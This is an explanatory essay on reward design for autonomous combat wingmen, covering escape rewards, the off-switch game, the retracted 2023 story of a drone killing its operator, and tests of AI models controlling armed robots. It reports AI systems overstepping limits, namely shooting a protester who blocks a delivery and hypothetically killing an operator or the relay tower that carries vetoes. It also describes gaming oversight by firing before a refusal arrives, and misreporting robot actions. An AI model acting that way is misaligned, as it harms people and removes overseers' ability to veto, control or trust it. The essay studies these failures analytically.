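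The team tested each version of the agent in 300 fights, 100 against each of three opponents. The earliest version compared won 157 and lost 105, while the version entered in the final won 191 and lost 57. Between the two, the team changed the number of policies, the selector's reward and the length of training, among other things, so the improvement cannot be attributed to any single change. Losses fell by 48 while wins rose by 34, so most of the improvement came from staying alive. In a duel, attack and self-preservation largely go together, because an agent that is shot down cannot win and has nobody else to protect.

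### An agent trained only to escape

Lockheed Martin's selector could choose a more careful way to fight, but it had no policy for escaping. In *Enhancing Aerial Combat Tactics through Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Selmonaj, Szehr and colleagues (2025) trained agents with both a fight policy and an escape policy. A commander policy chooses which one each aircraft uses. The teams contain two kinds of aircraft, a nimble one with rockets and a slower one with a longer-ranged cannon. Like AlphaDogfight's, the simulation gives the agents perfect information, but it is simpler because every aircraft stays at the same height.

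The reward for the escape policy is

R_esc = R_d + R_fr + R_b

- R_d is −2 if an opponent destroys the agent.
- R_fr is −2 if the agent destroys a friendly aircraft.
- R_b is −5 if the agent flies off the map.

Each term is zero if its event doesn't happen, so the best possible score is zero. The agent reaches it by staying alive, staying on the map and not hitting its own side. It gains nothing for distance, speed or kills.

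Selmonaj and colleagues also tried two bonuses for getting away. One added 0.1 points for every time step the agent spent more than 13 kilometres from its opponents and subtracted 0.1 for every step within 6 kilometres. The other added a speed condition, giving the bonus only above 600 knots and the penalty only below 300. Out of a possible 300 steps, agents trained with either bonus survived slightly fewer than those trained on penalties alone. They were also defeated more often in later tests, most clearly with the speed bonus.

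The researchers attribute this to the relative sizes of the rewards. An agent earned 0.1 points for each step at a safe distance, so it needed only 20 steps to cancel the penalty for being destroyed and 50 to cancel the penalty for leaving the map. Over a full fight it could collect as much as 30 points. An agent could therefore lose its aircraft and still finish with a positive score, which made the loss matter less in training.

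That explanation is probably incomplete, because an agent that dies early also loses the bonuses it would have earned later. Another reason is the size of the training map, a square 30 kilometres across. An agent trying to keep 13 kilometres from its opponents would often end up near an edge, and agents with the speed bonus did leave the area more often. The slower aircraft could never earn that bonus, because its top speed was exactly 600 knots.

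*Homotopy Based Reinforcement Learning with Maximum Entropy for Autonomous Air Combat* (Zhu, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) explains that an agent that scores only for winning may fly for a very long time before it happens to win and learns anything. Designers therefore add points for steps that seem useful, but those points can draw the agent away from its original task. Zhu and colleagues trained their agents by shifting gradually between a task with added points and the original task. These agents won an average of 67.4 per cent of fights against agents trained on either task alone.

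After choosing the penalty-only reward, Selmonaj and colleagues trained the escape policy further against their strongest fight policy. In fights with up to three aircraft on each side, the whole escaping team survived more than half the time. Its chances were lower in fights with more aircraft.

### Firing without a reward for it

Selmonaj and colleagues let the escaping agents fire their weapons but gave them no points for a kill. An agent can still improve its expected score by shooting if this makes it less likely to be destroyed. For example, an agent that loses 2 points when destroyed, and faces a 40 per cent chance of being destroyed by a pursuer, has an expected score of −0.8. If firing at the pursuer cuts that chance to 10 per cent, the expected score rises to −0.2, a gain of 0.6 points.

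This is the simplest version of the wingman that fires at the coastal radar to save itself. Leaving kills out of the reward might not stop a retreating wingman from firing. An engineer could prevent it by removing the weapon from the actions available during an escape. A penalty for firing would work only if it outweighed the survival benefit of firing. In this simulation, the only penalty for a bad shot is the 2 points lost for hitting a friendly aircraft, because there are no neutral aircraft.

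In recorded fights, the researchers noticed that agents also fled under the fight policy, sometimes off the map, especially when one side heavily outnumbered the other. They regard this as a possible failure, since only the commander should order an escape, and suggest that the agents had too little practice in lopsided fights. But agents under the fight policy also lose 2 points when an opponent destroys them, so it is not surprising that they learned to flee.

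In another experiment, the researchers penalized both the aircraft that fired on its own side and the aircraft it hit. Agents hit their own side less often, but more fights ended in draws, which the researchers took as a sign of greater caution. They kept the original reward because agents trained with it won more fights. An air force with pilots flying among the agents might accept more draws in exchange for less friendly fire.

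The commander policy has its own reward. It gains 1 point when one of its aircraft makes a kill and loses 1 when an opponent destroys one, or 2 when one leaves the map. The researchers tried adding 0.1 points for well-timed orders. One such order was to escape when an opponent within 5 kilometres was pointing almost straight at an aircraft that was facing away. They also compared commanders that picked each aircraft's target with commanders that could only order it to fight or escape. Each version played 1,000 fights of three against three:

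| Commander | Wins (per cent) | Losses | Draws | Orders to escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picks targets, points for timing | 63.7 | 16.2 | 20.1 | 12.9 |
| Picks targets, no points for timing | 55.9 | 20.2 | 23.9 | 17.8 |
| Fight or escape only, points for timing | 53.5 | 18.4 | 28.1 | 28.9 |
| Fight or escape only, no points for timing | 48.9 | 21.1 | 30.0 | 30.7 |

The best commander in this group ordered the fewest escapes, but fewer escapes are not always better. Another version, which could see three opponents instead of two, ordered escapes only 8.8 per cent of the time. It won 47.4 per cent of its fights and lost 26.7 per cent. The timing of escapes seems to matter more than their frequency.

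### Penalties for an approaching missile

Beyond visual range, an agent usually has to deal with missiles before it can see the enemy aircraft. *Evolutionary Enhanced Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Air Combat* (Li, Liu and Gao, 2026) simulated fights between two pairs of uncrewed aircraft over an area of 200 by 100 kilometres. Each aircraft carried four missiles. Agents chose from a short list of actions, including turning, diving, launching a missile and "notching", which means flying across the enemy's radar beam to make the radar lose track of the aircraft.

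Their reward has three parts. The result of the fight is worth +1,000 for a win or −1,000 for a defeat, multiplied by a weight of 0.3. Pointing at a nearby enemy earns up to 0.4 points at each step. And when a missile is on its way, the agent takes a penalty that grows as it approaches:

r_threat = −exp(−d_m / D_safe)

Here d_m is the distance to the missile and D_safe is a safety distance that the designers choose. This part also has a weight of 0.3, so the agent loses about 0.04 points a step when the missile is at twice the safety distance, 0.11 at the safety distance and 0.3 just before impact. An agent would need 1,000 steps at the maximum penalty to lose the 300 points that it loses in a defeat. The penalty signals danger to the agent long before it learns who won.

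The rule for deciding the winner also rewards survival. If time runs out after 15 minutes, the side with more aircraft left wins. A team that is one aircraft ahead could therefore win by running away until time runs out. Winning this way is a poor guide to how wingmen should act on a mission where they must cover someone else.

During training, the agents' win rate settled at about 90 per cent after roughly 1,000 of 2,500 practice fights. In the fight that Li and colleagues describe in detail, the agents first dodged incoming missiles, then turned back towards the enemy as the danger passed and attacked at closer range. This kind of evasion is useful because the wingman returns to its task. It is hard to say how much of this behaviour came from the missile penalty, because the researchers never removed the penalty when they tested the effect of removing other parts of their training method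 one at a time.

*Intent-Context Synergy Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous UAV Decision-Making in Air Combat* (Fu and Yang, 2026) describes a two-dimensional simulation, without missiles, in which an unarmed reconnaissance drone had to reach a target area past five hostile drones. The standard agent used one policy for the whole mission and succeeded in 64 per cent of tests. Splitting the work between policies for navigation, avoiding detection and breaking away from a pursuer raised this to 80 per cent. Adding software that predicted the hostile drones' movements raised it to 88 per cent and cut the average number of times they detected the drone from 1.15 to 0.24.

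Fu and Yang ran 50 tests for each method, so the last increase, from 80 to 88 per cent, is about four more successful flights. The larger gain suggests that a separate escape policy can help an agent finish its mission as well as survive. The system used the breakaway policy least, because the drone usually avoided trouble before it needed to flee. But the drone was alone and its whole mission was to get past the enemy, whereas a wingman that avoids danger may leave that danger to the pilot following it.

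### When to attack and when to withdraw

A calculation with invented figures shows how the cost of a loss changes an agent's choice. An autonomous wingman meets an enemy fighter. If it attacks, it has a 0.6 chance of a kill, worth 1 point, and a 0.3 chance of being lost. If it withdraws, it scores nothing either way. With *L* as the cost of losing the wingman, the expected score for attacking is

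0.6 × 1 − 0.3 × *L*

The agent attacks when *L* is 1, because attacking scores +0.3, and withdraws when *L* is 3, because attacking scores −0.3. Its choice switches at *L* = 2. The only difference between the two cases is the value of *L*, which an engineer sets in the reward function.

Suppose the wingman is escorting a crewed aircraft, and withdrawing would raise the probability of losing the crewed aircraft by 0.2. If the reward function subtracts 10 points for that loss, the added risk lowers the expected reward for withdrawing by 0.2 × 10 = 2 points.

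| What the reward counts | Attack | Withdraw | The agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wingman's loss at 1 | +0.3 | 0 | Attack |
| Wingman's loss at 3 | −0.3 | 0 | Withdraw |
| Wingman's loss at 3 and crewed aircraft at 10 | −0.3 | −2.0 | Attack |

When the score includes the crewed aircraft, attacking is better by 1.7 points. Attacking would still be better even if withdrawing added only 0.04 to the pilot's risk. The agent would withdraw only if the designers set the penalty for losing the wingman above about 8.7, nearly as high as the penalty for losing the pilot's aircraft.

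If the designers leave the pilot out of the reward, the agent is scored only on the second row, so it withdraws and scores well. Over 100 such encounters, withdrawing instead of attacking would save about 30 wingmen, but the air force would give up about 60 kills and lose about 20 more crewed aircraft. An engineer would find no fault in the software, because it would be doing what its training rewarded. A developer who tested it only by counting surviving wingmen would see an improvement.

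The reward has to value the crewed aircraft more than the wingman, or the agent may withdraw even when that puts the crewed aircraft at greater risk. Suppose withdrawing adds only 0.05 to the crewed aircraft's risk of loss. If that aircraft has a value of 10, withdrawing lowers the score by 0.5 points, so attacking, at −0.3, is still the better choice. If it has a value of 3, the same as the wingman, withdrawing lowers the score by only 0.15 and the agent leaves. None of the reward functions in these studies gives one friendly aircraft a higher value than another. AlphaDogfight had no friendly aircraft, and Li and colleagues settle an unfinished fight by counting survivors equally.

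Giving each agent a share of its teammates' rewards, so that what happens to them affects its own score, also has drawbacks. Selmonaj and colleagues added half of the teammates' rewards to each agent's own, and this performed worst of the three fight rewards they tested. The more agile aircraft did better in training, but the slower ones did worse, perhaps because they could collect points for fights that others had won. A direct penalty for losing the crewed aircraft might avoid this, but the simulation would have to include a crewed aircraft and enemies that attack it when the wingman leaves. Otherwise the agent would never receive the penalty. A reader commenting on Aviation Week's article suggested something similar for larger simulated fights, with rewards when the human survives and, where appropriate, when a wingman sacrifices itself.

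Valuing the pilot highly also gives a wingman an incentive to shoot before it is sure that a contact is hostile. In AlphaDogfight and in the simulations by Selmonaj, Li and Fu, every aircraft outside the agent's own team was an enemy, so the agents had no occasion to learn how sure they should be before shooting.

### From the simulator to a real aircraft

Simulators let developers compare agents under identical conditions. A developer can change one number in a reward function, run thousands of fights and see whether the agent flees more often or takes more head-on shots. This can also reveal unexpected tactics before anyone flies beside the agent. A developer could test the example above by raising the value of the wingman until it abandons the pilot.

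The win rates themselves are much weaker evidence of how a real aircraft would perform. The chances of a kill or a loss depend on how the simulator models weapons, sensors and the enemy's behaviour, and an error in any of these could change whether attacking or withdrawing scores better. An agent can also learn to exploit the simulator's mistakes. After AlphaDogfight, its manager, Col. Daniel Javorsek, told The Next Web (2020) that modelling and simulation was "doomed to succeed", and that the AI might have been relying on a digital quirk.

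Pope and colleagues found that the same trained agent, given the same inputs, sometimes won a fight on one kind of graphics processor and lost it on another. Its outputs differed by only about a millionth, probably because the processors rounded numbers differently, but the agent made 50 decisions a second and the differences added up. The team fixed the problem by cutting off the extra decimal places during training. Real sensors would introduce far larger errors, and the AlphaDogfight simulator had no sensor noise.

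Lockheed Martin planned to add incomplete information and random variation to its simulator, then move to small aircraft and eventually full-size ones. Li and colleagues also leave the move to real aircraft for future work. According to Freethink's *Watch the first AI vs. human dogfight using military jets*, DARPA put AI agents in control of a modified F-16 in December 2022, and its programme manager reported no major problems but some differences from the simulated results.

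## The 2023 story of a drone that killed its operator

In May 2023, five months after AI agents flew DARPA's modified F-16, a US Air Force colonel told a conference in London that a simulated drone had killed its operator. Within days of the story going viral, he admitted that no such simulation had taken place.

The colonel, Tucker Hamilton, was the Air Force's chief of AI test and operations and led a test group at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. He had helped develop a system that stops an F-16 from hitting the ground, which pilots had resisted because it takes control of the aircraft. The Royal Aeronautical Society hosted the conference. Its account, Robinson and Bridgewater's *Highlights from the RAeS Future Combat Air & Space Capabilities Summit*, says he warned against relying too much on AI because it is easy to deceive and finds unexpected ways to reach a goal.

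Hamilton's example was a drone trained to find and destroy surface-to-air missile sites. It scored points for each site it destroyed, but a human operator had the final say and sometimes refused permission. "So what did it do? It killed the operator," Hamilton said. The trainers then deducted points for killing the operator, so the drone instead destroyed the communication tower that carried the operator's orders. Hamilton argued that nobody should discuss AI without discussing ethics.

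### How the story spread

Robinson and Bridgewater put the story under the heading "AI – is Skynet here already?", a reference to the computer that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films. *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* (2023), by the British fact-checking organisation Full Fact, quotes a tweet that shortened the story to five brief sentences. Hundreds of people shared the tweet, and versions of the story also appeared on Facebook and in some news outlets.

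On 2 June the society added a notice saying that Hamilton had "mis-spoken". He now described the story as a thought experiment from outside the military. The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator* quotes him as saying that the Air Force had never run the experiment and did not need to run it to see that this was "a plausible outcome". An Air Force spokesperson, Ann Stefanek, also denied that any such simulation had taken place and suggested that people had taken an anecdote out of context. Hamilton's explanation that he misspoke fits the record better than Stefanek's suggestion, because Robinson and Bridgewater quote him as saying "We were training it in simulation".

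Some retellings still said there had been a simulation. Asia Times called it "startling" and wrote that the drone went on to destroy the missile site after the tower, which Hamilton hadn't said. It also attributed to Hamilton a list of safeguards, such as remote kill switches, that The War Zone's reporter had raised.

No evidence remains that the simulation happened, because Hamilton was the only source for it and he has withdrawn the claim. The denial still left some room for doubt. The War Zone pointed out that a press office at headquarters might not know about an obscure virtual test at Eglin, and Full Fact could not check every simulation that the Air Force or its partners had run. Full Fact also could not find out where the thought experiment came from.

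### Would killing the operator pay?

Hamilton still called the outcome plausible. Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, said in DefenseScoop's *What the Pentagon can learn from the saga* (2023) that he didn't think it could have happened as Hamilton described. Whether such an outcome is plausible depends largely on how the drone gets permission to fire.

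Suppose a drone finds 100 missile sites and scores 1 point for each one it destroys, but the operator would forbid it to attack 30 of them. The drone can leave the operator alone or kill the operator before the first attack.

| Rule for firing | Score with the operator alive | Score with the operator dead |
|---|---|---|
| The drone may fire only after a yes | 70 | 0 |
| The drone may fire unless it receives a no | 70 | 100 |

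If the drone needs approval for each attack, it can't score after killing the operator or destroying the tower that transmits the approval. Either act helps the drone only if it may treat silence as permission. Yet in Hamilton's account the operator approved each attack, and The War Zone asked whether the drone had somehow been able to rewrite its own limits. A designer can therefore remove this incentive by making the drone hold its fire unless it receives approval, although an enemy could then disarm it by jamming the link.

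If the drone can treat silence as permission, deducting points may not stop it from killing its operator. With a 20-point penalty for doing so, it still scores 80, more than the 70 it gets for obeying. A 50-point penalty would make obeying the better choice, but the drone could then destroy the tower without penalty and score 100. The War Zone asked why the imagined trainers used a penalty at all when they could have blocked attacks on friendly forces, for instance with no-fire areas. A list of forbidden targets can fail in the same way as a list of penalties, because somebody has to remember to include the tower. A list of permitted targets is safer because anything left off it by mistake stays off limits.

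### How the drone would have to learn it

Even if the scoring rewarded killing the operator, a drone trained by reinforcement learning would learn to do so only after hitting the operator by accident and then scoring more points. A programmer would have to build a simulation in which the operator has a position on the map, the drone can aim a weapon there, and a hit stops the refusals. Someone who only wanted the drone to practise accepting refusals could write the operator as a line of code that generates a refusal 30 per cent of the time, so the drone would have no operator to hit.

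None of the air-combat agents trained by Pope, Selmonaj, Li, Fu and their colleagues meets these conditions. In AlphaDogfight, each agent faced a single opponent and had no operator and no trigger. Li's agents could launch missiles, but nobody could forbid a launch, and Fu and Yang's reconnaissance drone was unarmed. Selmonaj's agents come closest, because they took orders from a commander and could shoot down their own side. But the commander was also software, with no aircraft or base, so the agents could not shoot at it. These are a few published systems, and an air force could train others in secret, but it would have to deliberately give them an operator they could kill.

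Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who has written several books on military AI, told DefenseScoop that learning agents often do surprising things. This often happens because an agent takes its instructions literally or finds a loophole in its scoring, and rarely because it understands its situation and turns on its controller. He gave the example of an agent that learned to play Tetris, which a player loses when the stack of blocks reaches the top. The agent paused the game just before the last block fell, so it never lost.

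A missile-hunting drone could find loopholes of that kind even if the operator were not on its map. If the operator needs five seconds to refuse and the drone may fire unless it receives a refusal, a drone that fires after four seconds will never lose a point to a veto. It might also learn to attack when the operator is busy with other requests. Trial and error could easily produce either habit, since the drone only has to vary its timing. Both would defeat human control without harming anyone on the drone's own side, and they would be harder to notice than an attack on the operator. A test that counted how often the drone disobeyed a refusal would show nothing wrong, because every refusal would arrive after the drone had fired.

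Shanahan and Hamilton are therefore both partly right. Ordinary training for air combat would not produce the events in the story, but a simulation with a vulnerable operator and a careless rule about silence might. Emelia Probasco, a former Navy officer at Georgetown University, told DefenseScoop that her first reaction was "this is why we test". Michael Horowitz, then a Pentagon official responsible for policy on emerging technology, said the thought experiment should increase confidence in the department because it showed people considering hazards before running even a simulation. However, the idea came from outside the military, which weakens his argument.

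### A reason to accept a refusal

Hamilton's drone lost points whenever the operator said no, and nothing in its scoring allowed for the possibility that the operator was right. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, examined what happens when a machine does allow for that. Their game has a robot and a human. The robot wants whatever is best for the human, but it isn't sure whether a certain action would be good or bad. It can do one of three things:

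- act without asking;
- tell the human what it plans and wait, so that the human can either allow the action or switch the robot off;
- switch itself off.

Suppose the robot is a wingman and the action is an attack on a radar. With invented figures, the attack is worth +10 if the radar is hostile, which has a probability of 0.6, and −20 if it is neutral, which has a probability of 0.4. Switching off is worth 0. If the wingman attacks without asking, the expected value is

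0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2

If it asks a pilot who always judges correctly, the pilot allows the good attack and stops the bad one:

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = +6

Asking the pilot scores 8 points more than acting alone and 6 more than switching off. The wingman has no reason to disable its off switch, because the pilot will use it only when the attack would do harm, so a refusal gives the wingman information it lacked. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that with a perfectly rational human, asking is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot is unsure whether the action would do good or harm.

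The wingman gains from asking only if it is unsure whether the radar is hostile. If it is certain, attacking is worth 10 and asking a perfect pilot is also worth 10. Any chance that the pilot will refuse by mistake then makes attacking without permission the better choice. Hamilton's drone is an extreme case, because it scored a point for every site it destroyed, whatever the operator knew.

The wingman's choice also depends on how reliable the pilot is. Suppose the pilot decides wrongly in a fraction *e* of cases, whether the radar is hostile or neutral. In the original example, asking is then worth 6 − 14*e*. When *e* exceeds about 0.43, this value is negative, and the wingman does better to switch itself off. It does not override the pilot, because it expects an attack to be worth −2, which is worse than switching off. A wingman overrides an unreliable pilot only when it expects the attack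 to do more good than harm, as the other rows of this table show.

| Probability that the radar is hostile | Value of attacking without asking | Value of asking a perfect pilot | Pilot's error rate above which the wingman stops asking | What it does then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | −2 | 6 | 43 per cent | Switches itself off |
| 0.80 | 4 | 8 | 33 per cent | Attacks |
| 0.95 | 8.5 | 9.5 | 9.5 per cent | Attacks |
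| 1.00 | 10 | 10 | 0 | Attacks |

A pilot dodging missiles might well get one decision in seven wrong. A wingman would still ask that pilot if it were 80 per cent sure, but not if it were 95 per cent sure. If the recognition software reports 95 per cent for radars of which only 60 per cent are hostile, the wingman will calculate an expected gain of 8.5 points from each attack but actually lose 2 on average. Overconfidence therefore both causes bad attacks and removes the human check that could have stopped them.

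Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a kinder model of human error, in which people make most of their mistakes when little is at stake. The probability that the human allows an action worth *U* is

1 / (1 + exp(−*U* / β))

where β measures how erratic the person is. With β at 10, the pilot would wrongly stop the attack on the hostile radar 27 per cent of the time but would wrongly allow the attack on the neutral one only 12 per cent of the time. In the original example, asking this pilot is still worth about 3.4 points. As β grows, the decisions become random, and a random refusal tells the robot no more than a lightning strike would. The paper's own example of a human who should not get an off switch is a toddler riding alone in a self-driving car.

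Designers can't solve the problem by making the machine doubt everything. A robot with too much doubt can't tell which actions are worth proposing. The paper's simulations show that the loss grows with the number of actions the robot can choose from, and a wingman in combat has a great many. In the game, asking also carries no penalty. If waiting for an answer let a missile get closer and so took away 5 points, the wingman that is 80 per cent sure would expect 4 points from attacking at once but only 3 from asking even a perfect pilot.

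The pilot's answer is also the robot's only source of information in the game. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with another source might disable its switch, use that source and then decide for itself. This limitation matters for a wingman because it has its own sensors. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended the result to any pattern of belief and human error, and found that the robot's choice depends on five statistics. That removes some unrealistic assumptions, but a designer would still need to know how often pilots are wrong under fire.

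Both papers are mathematical, and neither involved training an agent. The air-combat agents described earlier take their reward functions for granted, and in the off-switch game an agent that does so has no reason to defer to a human. They posed no threat to an operator only because they had none. An engineer who adds a pilot's veto to such an agent will have to decide how a veto affects the agent's score. *The Off-Switch Game* discusses an alternative by Soares and others, who tried to make an agent indifferent to being switched off. At best, that agent had no preference between switching itself off and disabling the switch, which would be of little use in an aircraft on a mission.

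### Five AI models and an armed robot

Air-combat agents can respond only to what their simulators contain. General-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots, have learned about guns, guards and off switches from text and pictures, so they could take an operator into account without anyone putting one in their training. That makes the missing conditions in Hamilton's story easier to meet, if anyone gives such a model a weapon.

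On 30 November 2026, Kezin, hronir and Chua published *We Gave Five AIs a Robot, a Package and a Gun*, which describes a test of this kind with a simulated robot. At each step, the model received a picture from the robot's camera and chose what to do with its tools, which included a gun. Its only task was to deliver a package, and nobody told it to shoot or to protect anyone. On the way, something happened that the task did not cover.

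In one scene, an aggressive protester blocked the entrance to a warehouse. GPT-5.6, an OpenAI model, shot the protester in 21 of 30 runs and then carried on with the delivery. In another scene, a man was beating a warehouse worker, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon shot the attacker in 20 of 30 runs. GPT-5.6 also shot in this scene. In one recorded run, it fired as soon as it turned and the beating came into view. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's Astra 6.2 never shot anyone.

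The two scenes raise different moral questions. Some people would defend shooting a man to stop a serious beating, at least if nothing milder would work, whereas the protester was mainly in the way. In both the protester's shooting and Hamilton's story, a machine removes a person who stands between it and its task. But the protester had no authority over the robot, so the scene does not show how GPT-5.6 would treat a supervisor who told it to stop.

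With 30 runs, the true rate at which GPT-5.6 shoots the protester could plausibly be between about 50 and 80 per cent. A model that never shot in 30 runs of a scene could still shoot up to about one time in ten. The difference between the models is too large to be due to chance, and Astra 6.2 comes from the same company as GPT-5.6, so such systems need not behave this way.

The test measured whether general-purpose models used force without being asked to. It did not measure self-preservation, because the robot never had to shoot to survive in the published scenes. It also did not involve the software that flies autonomous wingmen.

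Holding fire without orders is also different from refusing an order to attack, so an air force could not infer from a wingman's restraint that it would question a bad order. Vals AI's *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that models usually complied when asked to find people and targets in drone and satellite images, and often targeted civilians. In *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time*, Downing (2026) describes an experiment in which people told models to do dangerous things with a robot arm, such as stabbing a baby doll. OpenAI and Anthropic made the three models that never shot anyone on the delivery round, but models from both companies tried to carry out such tasks.

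Vals AI also found that models that had refused the task complied once they were led to treat it as a game. The delivery robot's world was also a simulation, so a model that treated it as one might have shot more freely than it would with a real gun. But a model that recognised it as a safety test might have behaved better than usual.

Written questions would not settle the matter. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) tested the five latest generally available Claude models in six everyday situations. The models nearly always behaved well when they read about a situation, but much less well when they steered a simulated robot through it, often because they misunderstood their surroundings. The smaller Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The researchers designed the situations to expose failures, so the figures are not estimates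 of everyday risk. They also found that a model may give people a false account of what its robot has done.

### Crime without survival

An experiment by the AI company Emergence had more to do with survival. Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive* describes a virtual world where groups of AI agents interact and share resources for weeks or months, with live real-world news and weather. Most tests of AI agents last hours or days. The researchers say that the longer period gave the models time to develop distinct personalities, and that this led some to commit crimes.

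The choice of model also seems to have mattered. Angelo (2026) reports in *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society* that Emergence ran five simulations with different models and that Claude's was the safest. xAI's Grok committed 180 crimes, and its society died out within four days.

The experiment is weak evidence about how a wingman would treat its pilot. An agent that steals or attacks to stay alive in a simulated society is competing with other agents, not defying the person in charge of it, as a wingman that ignored a stop order would be. The experiment is also not clear evidence that such behavior helps agents survive, since the society with 180 crimes lasted less than a week.

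## Measuring pilots' trust in the AI-flown X-62A

In December 2022, DARPA and the US Air Force began letting AI agents fly a real F-16 with people aboard, as part of Air Combat Evolution (ACE), the programme behind AlphaDogfight. Unlike people who watch a simulated robot, those aboard took a risk by trusting the AI. The flights were meant to test whether pilots would let an agent fly and whether researchers could measure how much the pilots trusted it.

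DARPA's *ACE* describes an intended division of work in which the human chooses the strategy, targets and weapon, and the software handles the manoeuvres and tactics of each fight. The pilot gains time for the wider battle only if they trust the software enough not to watch the dogfight closely. Lee, Breau and Erhardt wrote in the magazine Aerospace America that the programme's "obscured but foundational goal" was to learn what makes pilots trust AI wingmen.

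### From the first flights to the dogfights

The X-62A is a two-seat F-16 that engineers can program to handle like other aircraft. The Air Force Test Pilot School flies it from Edwards Air Force Base in California with safety pilots who can switch the AI off. The Aviationist's *Lockheed Martin Tests Missile Evasion AI on X-62 VISTA* (2026) reports 12 flights between 1 and 16 December 2022. ACE's agents fought simulated opponents at close range, while agents from an Air Force laboratory project fought beyond visual range.

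In late January 2023 the school held a "Trust Capstone" in simulators to gauge "pilot-agent alignment", according to DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). The term presumably means how closely an agent's choices matched what the pilots expected or wanted. DARPA announced the event without giving results and planned further trust flights in the X-62A that year.

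In September 2023, an AI agent flying the X-62A fought a crewed F-16 for the first time. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights. Defense One's *An AI took on a human pilot in a DARPA-sponsored dogfight* dates those flights from December 2022 to September 2023, but Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* places all 21 before the dogfights. Engineers could load new software while the jet waited to take off, and the crew could switch between versions of an agent in the air.

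The agent flew defensively at first. Later it met the F-16 nose to nose, and the two came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they were just over a second apart.

Training rules limited what the agents would do. They had consistently beaten human pilots in simulation, but no rule there stopped them from overstressing the airframe, so developers added structural limits before the live dogfights. Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World*, a developer's account, gives a minimum altitude of 10,000 feet and a minimum separation of 1,000 feet. Before an agent flew, Shield AI also expected it to make a kill in more than 90 per cent of its offensive fights and be shot down in fewer than 10 per cent of its defensive ones. In early flights, pilots found the agent too aggressive as it closed in for a gunshot. They suggested a rule tying its closing speed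 to its range, and engineers added this to its training.

Col. James Valpiani, the school's commandant, told Defense One that trust in ACE meant complying with "well-codified norms" while achieving the aims of the fight. That is a sensible standard for dogfighting, because pilots have learned from decades of collisions how much room to leave, but they have no comparable experience of how long an uncrewed wingman should stay under fire.

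Officials have kept the win-loss record secret, citing national security. The Associated Press's *An AI-controlled fighter jet took the Air Force leader for a historic ride* reported in May 2024 that some versions of the AI were already beating human pilots.

### The switch that nobody used

Kohler reports that the safety pilots never had to use their switch during the dogfights. ACE's manager, Lt. Col. Ryan Hefron, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that they never had to take control in the earlier flights either. The Air Current, an aviation news site, describes another safeguard, a system of automatic "safety trips" that monitors more than 200 limits. When the X-62A approaches one of them, the system disconnects the AI, steadies the aircraft and hands control to the safety pilot. The school's chief test pilot, Bill Gray, said that for a moment after a trip, things still look as if they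 are getting worse, and then they slowly improve.

The trips kept the risk of each test close to that of an ordinary F-16 flight. But a pilot who expects the trips to catch a mistake can wait longer before stepping in, so the fact that the pilots didn't use the switch is weaker evidence that they trusted the agent. Kohler gives no figure for how often the trips took over.

The number of flights is also small. Even if the crew never took over in 21 flights, the true rate of takeovers could plausibly be as high as one flight in eight. The software also changed so much between flights that they were not really 21 tests of the same agent.

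### Dodging missiles and intercepting a jet

In autumn 2025 the X-62A flew Have Remy, a project directly relevant to self-preserving tactics. Students at the school worked with Skunk Works, Lockheed Martin's advanced projects division, to train agents that evade surface-to-air missiles. Aerospace America reports that the developers trained the agents in simplified simulations with randomly varied conditions, hoping that real flight would fall within the range. At least five agents then flew in about half a dozen flights. Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026) reports more than 100 test points, the separate trials within those flights.

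The crew took off by hand, chose an agent and a scenario on a tablet, and pressed "go". The agent then flew the jet against a simulated missile until it dodged the missile, was hit or exceeded a safety limit. It mostly did what the crew expected, such as rolling upside down and pulling, or weaving. But once it turned left by banking right and pushing the nose away, which made the crew float out of their seats. Capt. Young Wu, a fighter pilot on the project, said that a pilot would not recognise some of the manoeuvres as traditional missile evasion.

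The participants said they were testing whether skills learned in simulation carried over to real flight, and they judged that the skills did. They did not aim to measure how often the agents survived, because some of the missiles were impossible to avoid.

By April 2026 the agents could also work from a live sensor. In the HAVE HEAT project, an agent used an infrared pod to find and intercept a real aircraft. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 intercepts in eight flights, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI-Driven X-62 Intercepts Crewed Jets in Test* identifies the target as a T-38 training jet. Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* describes a parallel project, HAVE HOLIDAYS, that tested rules to stop an agent from breaking limits set by its user. The X-62A is due to receive a radar next. According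 to Kohler's *X-62 VISTA begins upgrade program*, the upgrade will also let the school test how an agent works with other aircraft, which is closer to a wingman's job than a duel is.

### What researchers can measure

To say when trust is calibrated, Taylor (2022), in *Toward Calibrating Trust in Autonomy*, a presentation from the software company SoarTech, uses three probabilities:

- *P_auto* is the chance that the agent succeeds at a task.
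- *P_man* is the chance that the pilot would succeed at it by hand.
- *P_trust* is the pilot's estimate of *P_auto*.

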